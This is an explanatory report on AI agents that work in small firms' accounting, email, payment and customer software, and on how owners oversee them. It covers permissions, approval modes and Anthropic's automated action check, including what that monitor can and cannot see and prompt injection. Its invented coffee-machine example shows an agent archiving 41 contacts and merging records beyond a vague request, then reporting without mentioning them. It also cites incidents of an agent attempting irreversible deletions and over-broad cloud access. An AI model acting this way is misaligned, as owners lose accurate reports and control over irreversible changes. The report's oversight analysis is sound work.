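# AI agents that operate business software for small firms, and how people can oversee them

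## What these agents are and why small firms use them

An AI agent is software that works toward a goal over several steps, using tools that read or change things outside the conversation. The user states the goal in ordinary language, a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) chooses each step, and other software carries it out. Since 2025, AI companies have sold agents that can work in a firm's accounting package, inbox, customer list, website and payment service. In 2026 they began aiming these agents at small firms, meaning businesses with fewer than about 50 staff and usually no IT or security employee.

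Late invoices show how an agent differs from older software. If an owner asks a chatbot how to chase a customer, it writes a polite reminder, but nothing happens until the owner copies it into an email and sends it. Rule-based automation can act, but it repeats fixed steps. A rule that sends a reminder when an invoice is seven days late will also send it to the customer who paid by cheque that morning. An agent with the goal of chasing overdue money can list the unpaid invoices, compare them with the payments that came in, find an email in which one customer disputes the bill, and draft a different message for each customer. Because nobody wrote those steps in advance, the agent is useful for untidy work, but the owner cannot know beforehand exactly what it will do.

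Automation and agents are becoming harder to tell apart. Google's Workspace Studio lets office staff build automated "flows", and Daley (2026) announced in *Less switching, more flow* that Google's Gemini model would soon be able to complete tasks across several apps within those flows. A fixed sequence may then include a step that a model works out as it runs.

A *tool call* is a request that an agent makes to a program or service, such as "list unpaid invoices" or "send this email". A *read tool* only fetches information, while a *write tool* changes something, for example by sending, paying, editing or deleting. A mistaken read often wastes a few minutes, but a mistaken write can reach a customer or a bank.

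Agents can use a firm's software in two ways. A *connector* links the agent to a service through that service's programming interface, which is built for other programs to use. Many connectors follow a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). With *computer use*, the agent operates software as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Computer use works even with old desktop software that has no connector, but it also lets the agent click any button on the screen, whereas a connector allows only a fixed list of requests.

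A firm has a *human in the loop* when some actions cannot happen until a person approves them. Ochman (2026), in *What 1,000 small business owners taught us about AI*, describes a husband-and-wife branding agency in New Jersey that automated everything from proposal to contract but still had a person send every email to a prospective client.

### The products

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write and edit program files and run commands on a computer. Their makers built them for programmers, but the same abilities let them rename a thousand scanned receipts or repair a shop's website. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), more than 5 million people were using Codex each week in July 2026, and more than 1 million were using it for work outside software development.

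Desktop and browser agents use much the same technology as coding agents, with an interface designed for office work. Anthropic offers Claude Cowork, which runs in the Claude desktop app. OpenAI offers ChatGPT Work, which can use connected services, local files and a built-in browser, and on a desktop computer can click and type in the user's own programs. ChatGPT Work also runs *scheduled tasks*, jobs that the agent starts at set times or after some event, usually with nobody watching. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work* called the product "likely a rebrand of the coding tool for knowledge work" and compared it with Anthropic's move from Claude Code to Cowork. An owner may therefore be using an agent that can rewrite files, even though it looks like a chat window.

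OpenClaw is a free, open-source, self-hosted agent. Users install it on their own machine and instruct it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Because no vendor manages the installation, whoever installs it also has to decide what it may access.

Other agents are built into software that a firm already pays for. Gemini can now draft a document from an email thread, or build a spreadsheet from a folder of files, without the user leaving the app. Daley lists Business Standard and Business Plus, two of Google's plans for smaller businesses, among those that include these functions. Google also offers Gemini Spark, a personal agent that acts in Workspace apps under the user's direction. A broader Gemini agent works across Google Workspace, Slack and Microsoft 365, but it was open only to enterprise customers in a private preview when Sood (2026) reported on it in October in *Google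 just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work*.

Microsoft, Intuit (the owner of QuickBooks) and Shopify have built assistants into their products, called Copilot, Intuit Assist and Sidekick respectively. They also let outside agents connect to their products. Claude has connectors for QuickBooks and Microsoft 365, and OpenAI's *Introducing the ChatGPT for small business program* (2026) lists Intuit and Shopify among the partners whose add-ons and offers OpenAI selected for small firms. A firm can therefore have two agents working on the same books, one from its accounting software supplier and one from an AI company.

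### From Operator to Claude for Small Business

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use a web browser. On 17 July 2025, it merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which could also read connected email and documents, fill in forms and edit spreadsheets (OpenAI, 2025). Google began to roll out Workspace Studio on 3 December 2025, including on its Business Starter plan (Google, 2025). In April 2026, OpenAI introduced agents that a whole team could share. According to *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026), these agents can handle long-running workflows within permissions that the organisation sets.

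Anthropic launched Claude for Small Business, an add-on for Claude Cowork, on 13 May 2026. It connects to QuickBooks, PayPal, HubSpot (customer records and marketing), Canva (design), Docusign (contracts), Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Small Business*, it includes 15 ready-made workflows across finance, operations, sales, marketing, HR and customer service, and 15 "skills" for the repeatable tasks that owners said slowed them down most.

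In the payroll workflow, Claude compares the cash position in QuickBooks with money on its way from PayPal, builds a 30-day forecast, ranks the overdue invoices and queues a reminder for each. In the example in Anthropic's *Using Claude for your small business*, the owner gets a cash chart, a list of late payers with their payment history, and a clear assessment of whether the firm can cover payroll. Other workflows reconcile the books at month-end and write a plain-English profit-and-loss statement, or find a slow stretch in revenue and prepare a promotion for it. Through the connectors, Claude can also handle refunds in PayPal and send contracts out for signature, so the package includes tools that can make changes with real consequences.

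Accounts of the launch differ on how much human approval the workflows require. Quartz, citing Anthropic, reported that each workflow requires approval before anything is sent, posted or paid. Anthropic's announcement makes the same promise, but adds that users may approve the plan first or, "when you're ready, let it run end-to-end". Anthropic's *Claude for small business* also says buyers choose how often Claude asks, so approval is a setting that an owner can loosen.

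The products have kept changing since. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026, with a desktop version on every plan, including the free one, and started its small-business programme twelve days later. It has withdrawn ChatGPT agent, and its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, now sends users to ChatGPT Work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* that OpenAI began in November to let firms run their own "Business Agents" inside ChatGPT. An owner who wrote staff instructions for Operator in early 2025 would have had to rewrite them twice by the end of 2026.

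### How many small firms use them

The most reliable figures cover AI in general, not agents. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million, so each is surveyed once every twelve weeks. The survey asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions during the previous two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share that did between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. By December the latest figure was 25.0%, according to Goldman Sachs's reading of the Census data, reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

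The programmer Simon Willison broke the results down by size of firm. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, had an AI model chart the Census file, averaging six successive surveys up to early October 2026:

| Employees | Share using AI in any business function |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
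| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Below 50 employees, size makes almost no difference. Above that, use climbs steeply.

The Bureau has changed the wording of its question twice, which complicates any trend. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", which gave much lower numbers, so a chart that spans that date shows a jump caused by the change in wording. From 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, it asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The 25.0% figure probably comes from answers to that new question. It was 0.4 percentage points above the previous reading, too small a rise to be very informative.

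These figures count a firm that once used ChatGPT to polish an advert the same as a firm with an agent working in its ledger. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on a special supplement to the Census survey, found that 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

Surveys by companies with something to sell give higher numbers than the Census. Simply Business, which sells insurance to small firms, surveyed 1,047 US owners online between late 2025 and early 2026. Its report, *Small Businesses Are Using AI*, found that 62% use AI to run their business and 31% use it for bookkeeping and financial management. *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found 86% use among 2,474 owners, but all of them had taken part in the bank's own training programme, so they are not typical.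 Part of the gap with the Census also comes from the question, since people who have not used AI for a month can still answer yes to "do you use AI?"

Only one of these surveys counted agents. Bluehost, a web-hosting company, found that 276 of 350 owners (79%) had heard of AI agents and that 56 (16%) had one doing real work. Bluehost sells AI products on the same web page, and it does not explain beside these results how it chose the 350 owners. Its 16% also looks high next to the Census figure. If fewer than a quarter of small firms used AI of any kind in a given fortnight, about two in three of those users would need to have a working agent. Ochman, who heads Anthropic's small-business work in the US, held workshops for more than 1,000 owners and managers in mid-2026. Many of them used Claude's chat every day but had never tried Cowork or a connector, even though they were keen enough to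 give up half a day for AI training. The true share of small firms with an agent acting on their accounts is probably well below 16%.

### Why owners want them

Small firms use agents mainly to save time. OpenAI observes that the owner of a small firm has to be marketer, accountant, salesperson, operator and strategist at once. An agent takes over work that the owner would otherwise do in the evening or not at all. It is also cheap. In Goldman's survey, 73% of owners spend $100 a month or less on AI, far less than a part-time employee would cost.

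When Anthropic asked people who signed up for its workshops what they wanted from AI, about two-thirds of the requests were about running the business and a third were about growing it. After marketing, the most common use was reporting, such as combining numbers from three systems into one Monday summary. Ochman also describes a five-person trucking compliance firm in Tennessee that lost 60% of its clients in a downturn and then got 30 days' notice from its main software supplier. The staff rebuilt the system themselves with Claude, and their error rate on fuel tax filings fell from 7% to zero. This success story comes from a vendor, and nobody counts the rebuilds that failed.

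The owners Bluehost surveyed had different priorities for an agent, ranking website updates and marketing highest and customer service and inventory lower. Bluehost, a web host, and the maker of a back-office agent each found demand for the kind of product it sells. Simply Business found that only 10% of owners would let AI handle their business insurance.

### What sets a small firm apart

In a large company, one employee asks for an agent, an administrator decides what it can reach, a manager approves the payment and an accountant checks the ledger afterwards, so several people have a chance to catch a mistake. In a small firm, the owner often does all four jobs and also bears the loss. Simply Business points out that there is no corporate legal team to deal with the consequences.

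Many safeguards also depend on staff that a small firm lacks. OpenAI lets administrators on its Enterprise and Edu plans decide centrally who can use ChatGPT Work, which tools it can connect to and what actions it can take. These controls help only if someone has the job of administrator. Some small firms are exceptions. A 20-person back-office company in Dallas, which handles its clients' payroll data, built a register of every Claude workflow and a filter for personal information before it gave staff access to Claude.

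Access is another difference. Anthropic tells buyers that existing permissions carry over, so an employee who cannot see something in QuickBooks cannot see it through Claude. This protects a firm that has given each person a limited account, but it does little for an owner whose single login opens the books, bank feed, payroll and customer list, because an agent using that login can open them too.

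Large companies can also test new software on a copy of their systems, where a wrong deletion harms nobody. A small firm usually has one set of books, one mailing list and one PayPal account, all of them live, so even the first invoice reminder its agent sends goes to a real customer.

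## How an instruction becomes an action on a business account

Engineers call the software that carries out an agent's steps the *harness*. It gives the model information, runs the tool calls the model writes, and returns the results. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. All eleven run some version of the same cycle, in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result.

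### The cycle

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* sets out the cycle for Claude. In outline:

1. The harness sends the model the user's instruction, the stored context and a description of each available tool.
2. The model works out what to do next and replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both.
3. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness checks it against the user's permission settings, then carries it out or refuses it.
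4. The harness adds the result, or the refusal, to the conversation and goes back to step 2.
5. If the reply contains no tool call, the harness stops and shows the text to the user as the agent's report.

The stored context in step 1 includes the vendor's standing instructions and the conversation so far, and can also include preferences from earlier sessions. Anthropic says that if an owner tells Claude's invoice workflow that the firm chases unpaid invoices at 15 days, Claude saves the change for the next run. A remark in one session can therefore affect who gets an email months later.

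Each connector tool has a name and a description of the inputs it accepts. Under the Model Context Protocol, the model chooses when to call one. Owners don't have to name a tool, and they may not know which ones the agent used.

An agent plans throughout the cycle. In Anthropic's example, a programmer asks Claude to fix some failing tests. Claude runs the tests and sees three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. It could not have chosen the edit before reading the files. Many agents also have a plan mode, in which they propose steps before changing anything, but the later steps still depend on what they find.

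Results come back as text when the agent uses a connector or runs a program, and as a screenshot when it operates the screen. The model has no information about the account beyond these results. If the accounting software returns the first 50 of 80 unpaid invoices, the agent has to detect that the list is incomplete and request the rest.

The cycle continues after a refusal. The model receives a rejection message in place of the result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. An owner who refuses one email may then see the agent propose another way to reach the same customer.

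The cycle normally ends when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information, as Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes. Developers who build on Claude can cap the number of turns or the cost, but neither cap is on by default. Barbaste and colleagues found a default limit of 100 turns in Google's Gemini CLI and none in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. If the model in Hermes, another open-source agent, tries to finish without testing its latest code changes, the harness makes it continue. This check suits code because a program can run the tests, but no test can show whether a particular customer should have received a reminder.

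### Three routes into an account

Besides using a connector or operating the screen, an agent can write and run a program, for example to sort invoices exported from the accounts. These three methods give the agent different information and leave different traces.

| | Connector | Code run on a computer | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Labelled data, such as an invoice number, amount and due date | The contents of files and whatever the program prints | A picture of the screen |
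| How exact its actions are | One request from a fixed list, with the inputs filled in | Exact and repeatable, but one command can change thousands of files | Clicks and typing, which can land on the wrong button or field |
| What record remains | The request and reply in the agent's session, and usually an entry in the service's own history | The program and its output in the session, and the changed files, often without the earlier versions | Screenshots and clicks in the session; the service may record the change as the user's own |

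Claude Cowork tries connectors first, then a browser, and operates the rest of the screen only when neither works. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, fetching messages from the chat service Slack takes seconds through a connector, but takes much longer and is more error-prone on the screen. The screenshots Claude uses to operate the screen also capture anything else in view, such as a payslip open in another window.

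Computer use is also hard to confine. Anthropic warns that there is no sandbox, or sealed-off area, between Claude and the user's programs. A click on a link in an email can open Chrome even if the user never gave Claude access to it. Anthropic strongly advises against managing financial accounts this way. This is a problem for a firm with old desktop accounting software, because the screen may be the only way for an agent to change anything in it. The firm can more safely export its unpaid invoices to a file, let the agent draft reminders from that, and send them by hand.

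The session record is useful only if someone can find and read it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, activity on Team and Enterprise plans can stream to a security monitoring system. Few firms with five staff run such a system, so most depend on the agent's transcript and whatever history QuickBooks or HubSpot keeps.

An agent can also change its method partway through a job. Way We Do's *Testing Claude CoWork* describes trying Claude Cowork on a monthly chore that the company's staff dreaded, collecting receipts from the software services it subscribes to. Staff told the agent in plain English to fetch the receipts, then watched it open the websites, log in and click through the menus to the billing pages. One site had no download button. A person would have printed the page to a PDF, but the agent wrote a Python program to produce one. The receipt came out clean, though it took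 several minutes, compared with about one minute for a person.

Nobody had asked for a program, but the staff worried more about the browser. It was already logged in to other systems, so the agent could have reached email and financial accounts while looking for receipts. The company now gives agents separate browser profiles and fewer logins. Way We Do sells help with business procedures, so it has a reason to stress the need for control, but it describes specifically what the agent did and admits that the agent was slow.

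### From tools that read to tools that act

The largest study of agents' tools suggests a rapid move from reading to acting. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected MCP *servers*, packages of one or more tools that connect an agent to a service. A search of GitHub, where programmers publish code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, produced 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates, entries nobody had starred and pages that were not working servers, Stein had 19,388 servers containing 177,436 tools, all published between November 2024 and February 2026.

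An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools by what they do. *Perception tools* access and read data, *reasoning tools* analyse it, and *action tools* are write tools, broadly defined to include logging in and running code. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

Stein estimated how much people used the tools from monthly downloads. Over 16 months, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%, and from 21% to 71% among tools published by registered companies. Action tools made up only 36% of the tools on offer, so availability alone doesn't explain their share of downloads. Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. These tools give the agent the most freedom, and they make it hardest for the owner to predict what it will click.

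Tools for business management, finance and customer service made up 18% of the tools published but only about 4% of downloads. The number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, when about one server in twelve could make a payment. This 34-fold increase roughly matched the growth in all public tools, which was about 36-fold. Stein also found a trend toward cryptocurrency, where payments are harder to reverse.

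Downloads are a weak measure of use because they count installations, not tool calls. Stein treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a developer who installs a package of twenty tools and uses only one is counted as using all twenty. The data also cover only 3,854 of the servers and leave out the ready-made connectors in products such as Claude, which small firms are most likely to use. The study is good evidence that developers wanted agents that act, but it cannot show how many small firms let an agent pay a bill.

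### One instruction, fourteen tool calls

An invented example shows how the cycle and the tools work together. The owner of a five-person firm that rents out coffee machines types, "Chase everyone who is overdue and tidy up the customer list". The agent has connectors to the firm's accounting software, PayPal account, mailbox and customer database. It has no ready-made instructions for either job, and the owner has let it act without asking first.

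| Call | What the agent does | What comes back | What the owner left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (read) | Lists unpaid invoices due before today | Seven invoices from six customers, 1 to 70 days late, $5,595 in all | How late is "overdue"? |
| 2 (read) | Lists the past week's PayPal payments | A deli paid its $310 bill yesterday, but the books do not show it yet | How far back should the agent look for payments? |
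| 3 (read) | Searches the mailbox for the six customers | A gym disputes its $975 bill because the machine broke down | Should the agent read email for this job? Should it chase a disputed bill? |
| 4 (read) | Looks up how the other four customers have paid before | A café and a dentist usually pay on time; a hotel and a caterer often pay late | Does a good record earn a gentler message? |
| 5–8 (write) | Sends four reminders, covering $4,310 | Four confirmations | What tone? Send, or only draft? |
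| 9 (read) | Fetches the contacts in the customer database | 212 contacts | Is this the "customer list", or is it the one in the accounts? |
| 10–12 (write) | Merges three pairs of similar contacts | Three merged records | Are they really the same customers? Which details should survive? |
| 13 (write) | Adds 18 missing phone numbers from email signatures | 18 updated contacts | May the agent add details that nobody has checked? |
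| 14 (write) | Archives 41 contacts with no activity for two years | 41 fewer contacts | Does "tidy" permit removing anyone? |

The agent then stops and reports that it has sent four reminders and tidied the customer list, but it does not mention the gym or the 41 archived contacts. The owner's eleven-word instruction has led to nine changes to the firm's records and correspondence.

Who gets an email depends on the definition of "overdue." The dentist is one day late, the café three days, and the hotel and the caterer several weeks. The agent counted all four as overdue. Anthropic's *invoice-chase*, the instruction file behind the reminders in Claude for Small Business, sets the threshold at more than one day late, which would exclude the dentist. A firm that waits 15 days before sending reminders would email only the hotel and the caterer.

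Recent payments raise a similar problem. With Anthropic's file, Claude marks any customer with a recent payment as "possibly paid" and leaves them out, so the deli wouldn't get a reminder if it had just paid. But Claude checks only the last seven days of PayPal payments, because wider searches run into PayPal's limit on requests, and the owner probably never considered how far back it should look. If the deli had paid ten days ago and nobody had updated the books, it could still get a reminder.

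The owner did not tell the agent to look for disputes. The agent happened to search the mailbox and leave the gym out. If it had skipped that search (call 3), the gym would have received a payment demand after it had already explained why it would not pay. Anthropic's main instruction file has no rule for disputed invoices either. Implexa's *invoice payment chaser*, a set of instructions for the same job, does pause disputed invoices, but only after the owner has flagged them. That rule does not help an owner who knows about the broken machine but has not recorded the dispute.

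Anthropic's file instructs Claude to sort customers into good payers, occasional late payers and repeat late payers, and to write to them gently or firmly depending on the group. Payment history is a sensible guide, but it leaves out much of what an owner knows. For example, a hotel that pays late every month may still be the firm's biggest customer, with a contract up for renewal in January.

"Tidy" is the vaguest word in the instruction, and small firms are likely to use it. Anthropic's *How to install and use the Claude for Small Business plugin* includes "Tidy up the CRM" in a sample prompt (a CRM is a customer database). In Anthropic's *crm-cleanup*, the instruction file for that job, tidying covers sales deals with no activity for 14 days, likely duplicates and missing details. Claude must never delete a record, and it must show the owner each pair of duplicates side by side and wait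 for approval before merging them. It must also link to every record it changes. The agent in the example had no such rules, and links would have made its final report far more useful. It archived 41 contacts because the database showed no emails, calls or meetings with them, but a restaurant that rings the owner's mobile every spring can also have no activity in the database, just like one that has closed.

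The agent also had to guess which list the owner meant. Anthropic's *crm-maintenance*, a companion file, tells Claude to ask the owner when a request such as "update HubSpot" could mean several things. A wrong guess is harder to repair in some lists than in others. Intuit's *Merge duplicate customers in QuickBooks Online* warns that a merge is permanent, so if the agent had merged customers there instead, the firm could not have undone it.

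These instruction files are written in plain English, and the model reads them along with the owner's request. They settle many of the open questions in advance, but they do not disable the tools that send and merge. Anthropic says its similar rules for computer use "aren't absolute". Blocking a tool call outright requires a permission setting in the harness.

The owner could also have asked for less. In one sample prompt from OpenAI's *Intuit QuickBooks*, an add-on for ChatGPT, the user asks which five late payers to contact first, based on how much each one owes and how late the payment is. The agent only has to produce a list, so it doesn't need any write tools.

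### Who makes the decisions

Fourteen actions from one prompt is not unusual. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude Code took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100.

Anthropic also measured how users and Claude divided the decisions. An AI model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and credited each one to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) from execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

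Claude took more actions per prompt when it made more of the decisions. It took about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Claude also took more actions per prompt for users who knew the subject well, with about 12 for experts and five for novices.

Under Anthropic's definitions, deciding what counts as overdue and what "tidy" permits is planning. The coffee-machine owner decided that the agent should chase and tidy, and left nearly all the other planning to it. The owner's share of the planning was probably much smaller than the 70% that users had in Anthropic's data, where a typical session had about four prompts and each new prompt let the user decide something more. Execution decisions also carry different risks in an office. A programmer can usually test a bad command or edit before customers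 see the result, but a badly worded reminder reaches the customer as soon as the agent sends it.

The figures come from the company that sells Claude Code and are based on a model's reading of the sessions. Every decision has equal weight in the percentages, so choosing a file name counts as much as choosing to delete the file. More than half of the sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code, and only 13% produced data analysis or prose, although people in business and finance were the second-largest occupational group after software workers.

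Anthropic's study also leaves out sessions that ran without a user taking part, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. A small firm's scheduled tasks would fall into that group. If the coffee-machine owner scheduled the same eleven-word instruction for every Monday at 6 a.m., the agent would have to decide whatever the instruction leaves open again each week, and it might decide differently each time.

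## What an agent can reach and which actions wait for approval

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, the impact of an agent's error depends almost entirely on two settings, what the agent can read and what it may do. If the coffee-machine owner had blocked the tool that sends email, the agent could still have found the gym's complaint and drafted the four reminders, but it could not have sent them. If it had been unable to read the mailbox, it would probably have missed the complaint and sent the gym a reminder too.

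Where the agent runs matters much less than what it can reach. Cowork runs its programs in a temporary, isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, which keeps faulty code away from the owner's computer and network. This isolation doesn't protect the firm's customer list, because the agent reaches it through a connector.

### Why an owner's login reaches so far

An agent that works through a connector usually uses the account that the user signs in with, not one of its own. Anthropic says Claude can access only what that account can access. An owner's account usually has access to everything in the firm's software.

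According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the agent's settings control when ChatGPT may read from a connected account or act in it, but they don't change what the account can access. Claude's users can also block individual connector tools, but the remaining tools can still reach the same data as before. If a tool searches the whole mailbox, the agent can find letters from the bank and a job applicant's CV as easily as a complaint from a gym.

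An agent's access also grows with each service it is connected to. In a larger firm, the person who chases invoices might see the ledger but not the managing director's email. The coffee-machine agent had access to the ledger, PayPal, the mailbox and the customer database. Anthropic's small-business package now connects to about 30 services, and an owner can link accounting, email and payments with one click each.

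ChatGPT Work's cloud browser saves cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in, so the agent can return to a site later without logging in again, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*. The owner can clear these cookies for one site or for all sites.

On the owner's computer, Cowork can open only the folders the owner has connected, but this limit does not apply to computer use. Claude asks before using each program for the first time. Once the owner agrees, it can open, change or delete files through that program, even outside the connected folders. Anthropic blocks investment and cryptocurrency apps by default. It offers computer use on the Pro plan, which is for one person, but not on the Team plan, so a sole trader can turn on a riskier tool than a ten-person firm on the Team plan can.

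### Claude Cowork's three modes

In Cowork, a connector action may or may not wait for the user, depending on two things. The user picks a mode for the whole task (Manual, Auto or Skip), and each connector tool also has a permission of its own. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains how they combine:

| The tool's permission | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
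| Always allow | Runs | Runs without an automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs, unless an automated check flags the action as risky | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The *automated action check* in Auto mode is an AI model that reviews actions in place of the user. Skip mode has no such check, and Anthropic recommends it only for people who completely trust every connector, file and app involved.

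"Always allow" is easy to misjudge. Suppose an owner tires of approving invoice reminders and chooses "Always allow" for the tool that sends email. If the owner later switches to Auto mode, that tool also skips the automated check, so the emails go out without any review. A tool left on "Needs approval" would still go through the check. The exception for destructive tools may not help, since Anthropic's example is a tool that deletes data, and a connector's maker may not classify sending email as destructive.

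"Always ask" is a newer permission that Anthropic is still rolling out. It covers one tool at a time, so a firm with two tools that send email must set it on both. The owner's answer replaces the automated check for that tool, so the owner is the only reviewer.

Under a separate Cowork rule, Claude must by default get the user's explicit permission before it permanently deletes a file, but Anthropic warns that this protection does not extend to computer use. The rule would not have applied when the coffee-machine agent archived 41 contacts, because those were records in a customer database. Under Cowork's rules, the mode and the tool's permission would have determined whether the agent had to ask.

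The browser has stricter rules. As of August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that Claude must not take in any mode, including purchases, financial transactions and permanent deletions. But the PayPal connector in the small-business package can handle refunds, so Claude's refusal to move money in the browser doesn't mean that it can't do so elsewhere.

### How the automated check works

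Anthropic has published the design of Claude Code's check and says it used test results from Claude Code to strengthen Auto mode in all its products. Cowork's version may differ in detail.

Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, refuse it or require the user's approval. It then allows most reading, and most edits inside the project folder, without a check. Nearly everything else is checked first, including commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

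Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check with two stages. A fast filter gives only a yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but also let through a few additional dangerous actions.

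The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the tool results, which could contain *prompt injection* (instructions that an outsider has hidden in something the agent reads). A separate program scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

This design protects the check from manipulation, but it also withholds facts that matter in an office. If Cowork's check works the same way for connectors, it would receive the owner's instruction to chase everyone overdue and a proposed email asking the gym for $975. The email fits the instruction, but the gym's complaint is in a search result, which the check would not receive. The check can assess whether an action fits the instruction, but not whether the customer has already paid or has a good reason not to. When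 Claude is using a browser or the screen, Cowork's check does get the latest screenshot, which gives it somewhat more information.

The check interprets the user's permission narrowly, so anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of a program's code, and Claude tried to delete copies on a shared server. Anthropic says the check would block this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another incident, in which Claude had to set up read-only access to billing and the check stopped it from using a role with full control of the cloud account.

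"Tidy up the customer list" is as vague as "clean up old branches", but the check is less certain to stop the agent from archiving 41 contacts. Archiving is usually reversible, and Claude Code's default list of blocked actions mostly concerns programming, such as deleting stored data in bulk, publishing passwords and changing live systems. Some entries would also apply in an office: the check blocks messages that include sensitive details, for example, unless the user has authorised sending them to that recipient. The list has no entry for a disputed invoice or a customer whom the owner would rather telephone.

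Users can add limits in conversation. If someone tells Claude Code to wait for a review before publishing, the check blocks publication until the user lifts the limit. Anthropic warns that the limit can disappear in a long session, when the software condenses earlier messages to save space. A rule in the settings is not lost this way. To give permission in conversation, the user must name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, and the permission normally covers that action once.

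When the check blocks an action, Claude gets a reason and looks for a safer approach or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses Auto mode and goes back to asking for approval. Users cannot change these numbers. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. Cowork also goes back to asking after repeated blocks, but Anthropic does not say how many.

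In Claude Code, auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or an instruction file calls for them. This is convenient for a programmer who can test the result, but it could lead the coffee-machine owner's agent to pick its own definition of "overdue" when it might otherwise have asked. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions and recommends closely supervising work that involves money or messages sent in the user's name.

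### When nobody is there to ask

A scheduled task has the same connectors and skills as an ordinary Cowork task. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, it runs on Anthropic's servers even when the owner's computer is off, unless the owner ties it to a folder on that computer. The owner can set each task's own approval mode when creating the task by hand and can change it later.

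A task scheduled for 6 a.m. on a Monday may run when nobody is available to approve its actions. If it needs a tool set to "Always ask", it may wait for an answer or finish without using the tool. The owner could arrive to find the invoice list ready but the reminders unsent, which is easy to fix. The owner can also let that one task use the tool on every future run. The reminders then go out on time, but the owner has approved the emails before they are written.

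Claude Code's cloud-based scheduled jobs, called routines, had no approval prompts when Anthropic documented them in April 2026. Each new job included every connector the user had linked, unless the user removed some, so a job that needed only the sales figures could also start with access to the mailbox. By August, Anthropic had specified that the saved instruction sets Claude's task but does not count as consent to particular actions during the run.

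The two limits on blocked actions also work differently when there is no user to ask. Claude Code originally ended an unattended run that reached either limit. Now it skips the blocked action and continues. This makes a long job more likely to run to the end, but it may complete only some of its steps, such as six of eight.

Anthropic advises Cowork users not to schedule tasks that send messages, make purchases or do anything else that is hard to undo. Yet in its marketing, Anthropic tells small firms that they can set up follow-ups and overdue invoices once and have them run on a schedule.

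### Automatic approval becomes the default

Auto mode spread quickly in the second half of 2026. On 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It was already the default that month in the browser side panel that runs Cowork. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on the same three plans would follow the next week. By November, Claude Code started in Auto mode on every plan unless the user had chosen another default.

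Small firms get the new default. Anthropic recommends its Pro plan for a business of one and Team for anything larger, and says most owners who use its small-business package have fewer than ten people. In the Claude apps, Enterprise customers still start in Manual mode, except in the browser side panel. Large companies with IT departments therefore start with the more cautious setting, while a café owner has to find it and select it. Anthropic defends the change by arguing that its check catches more dangerous commands than people who have grown used to clicking "approve".

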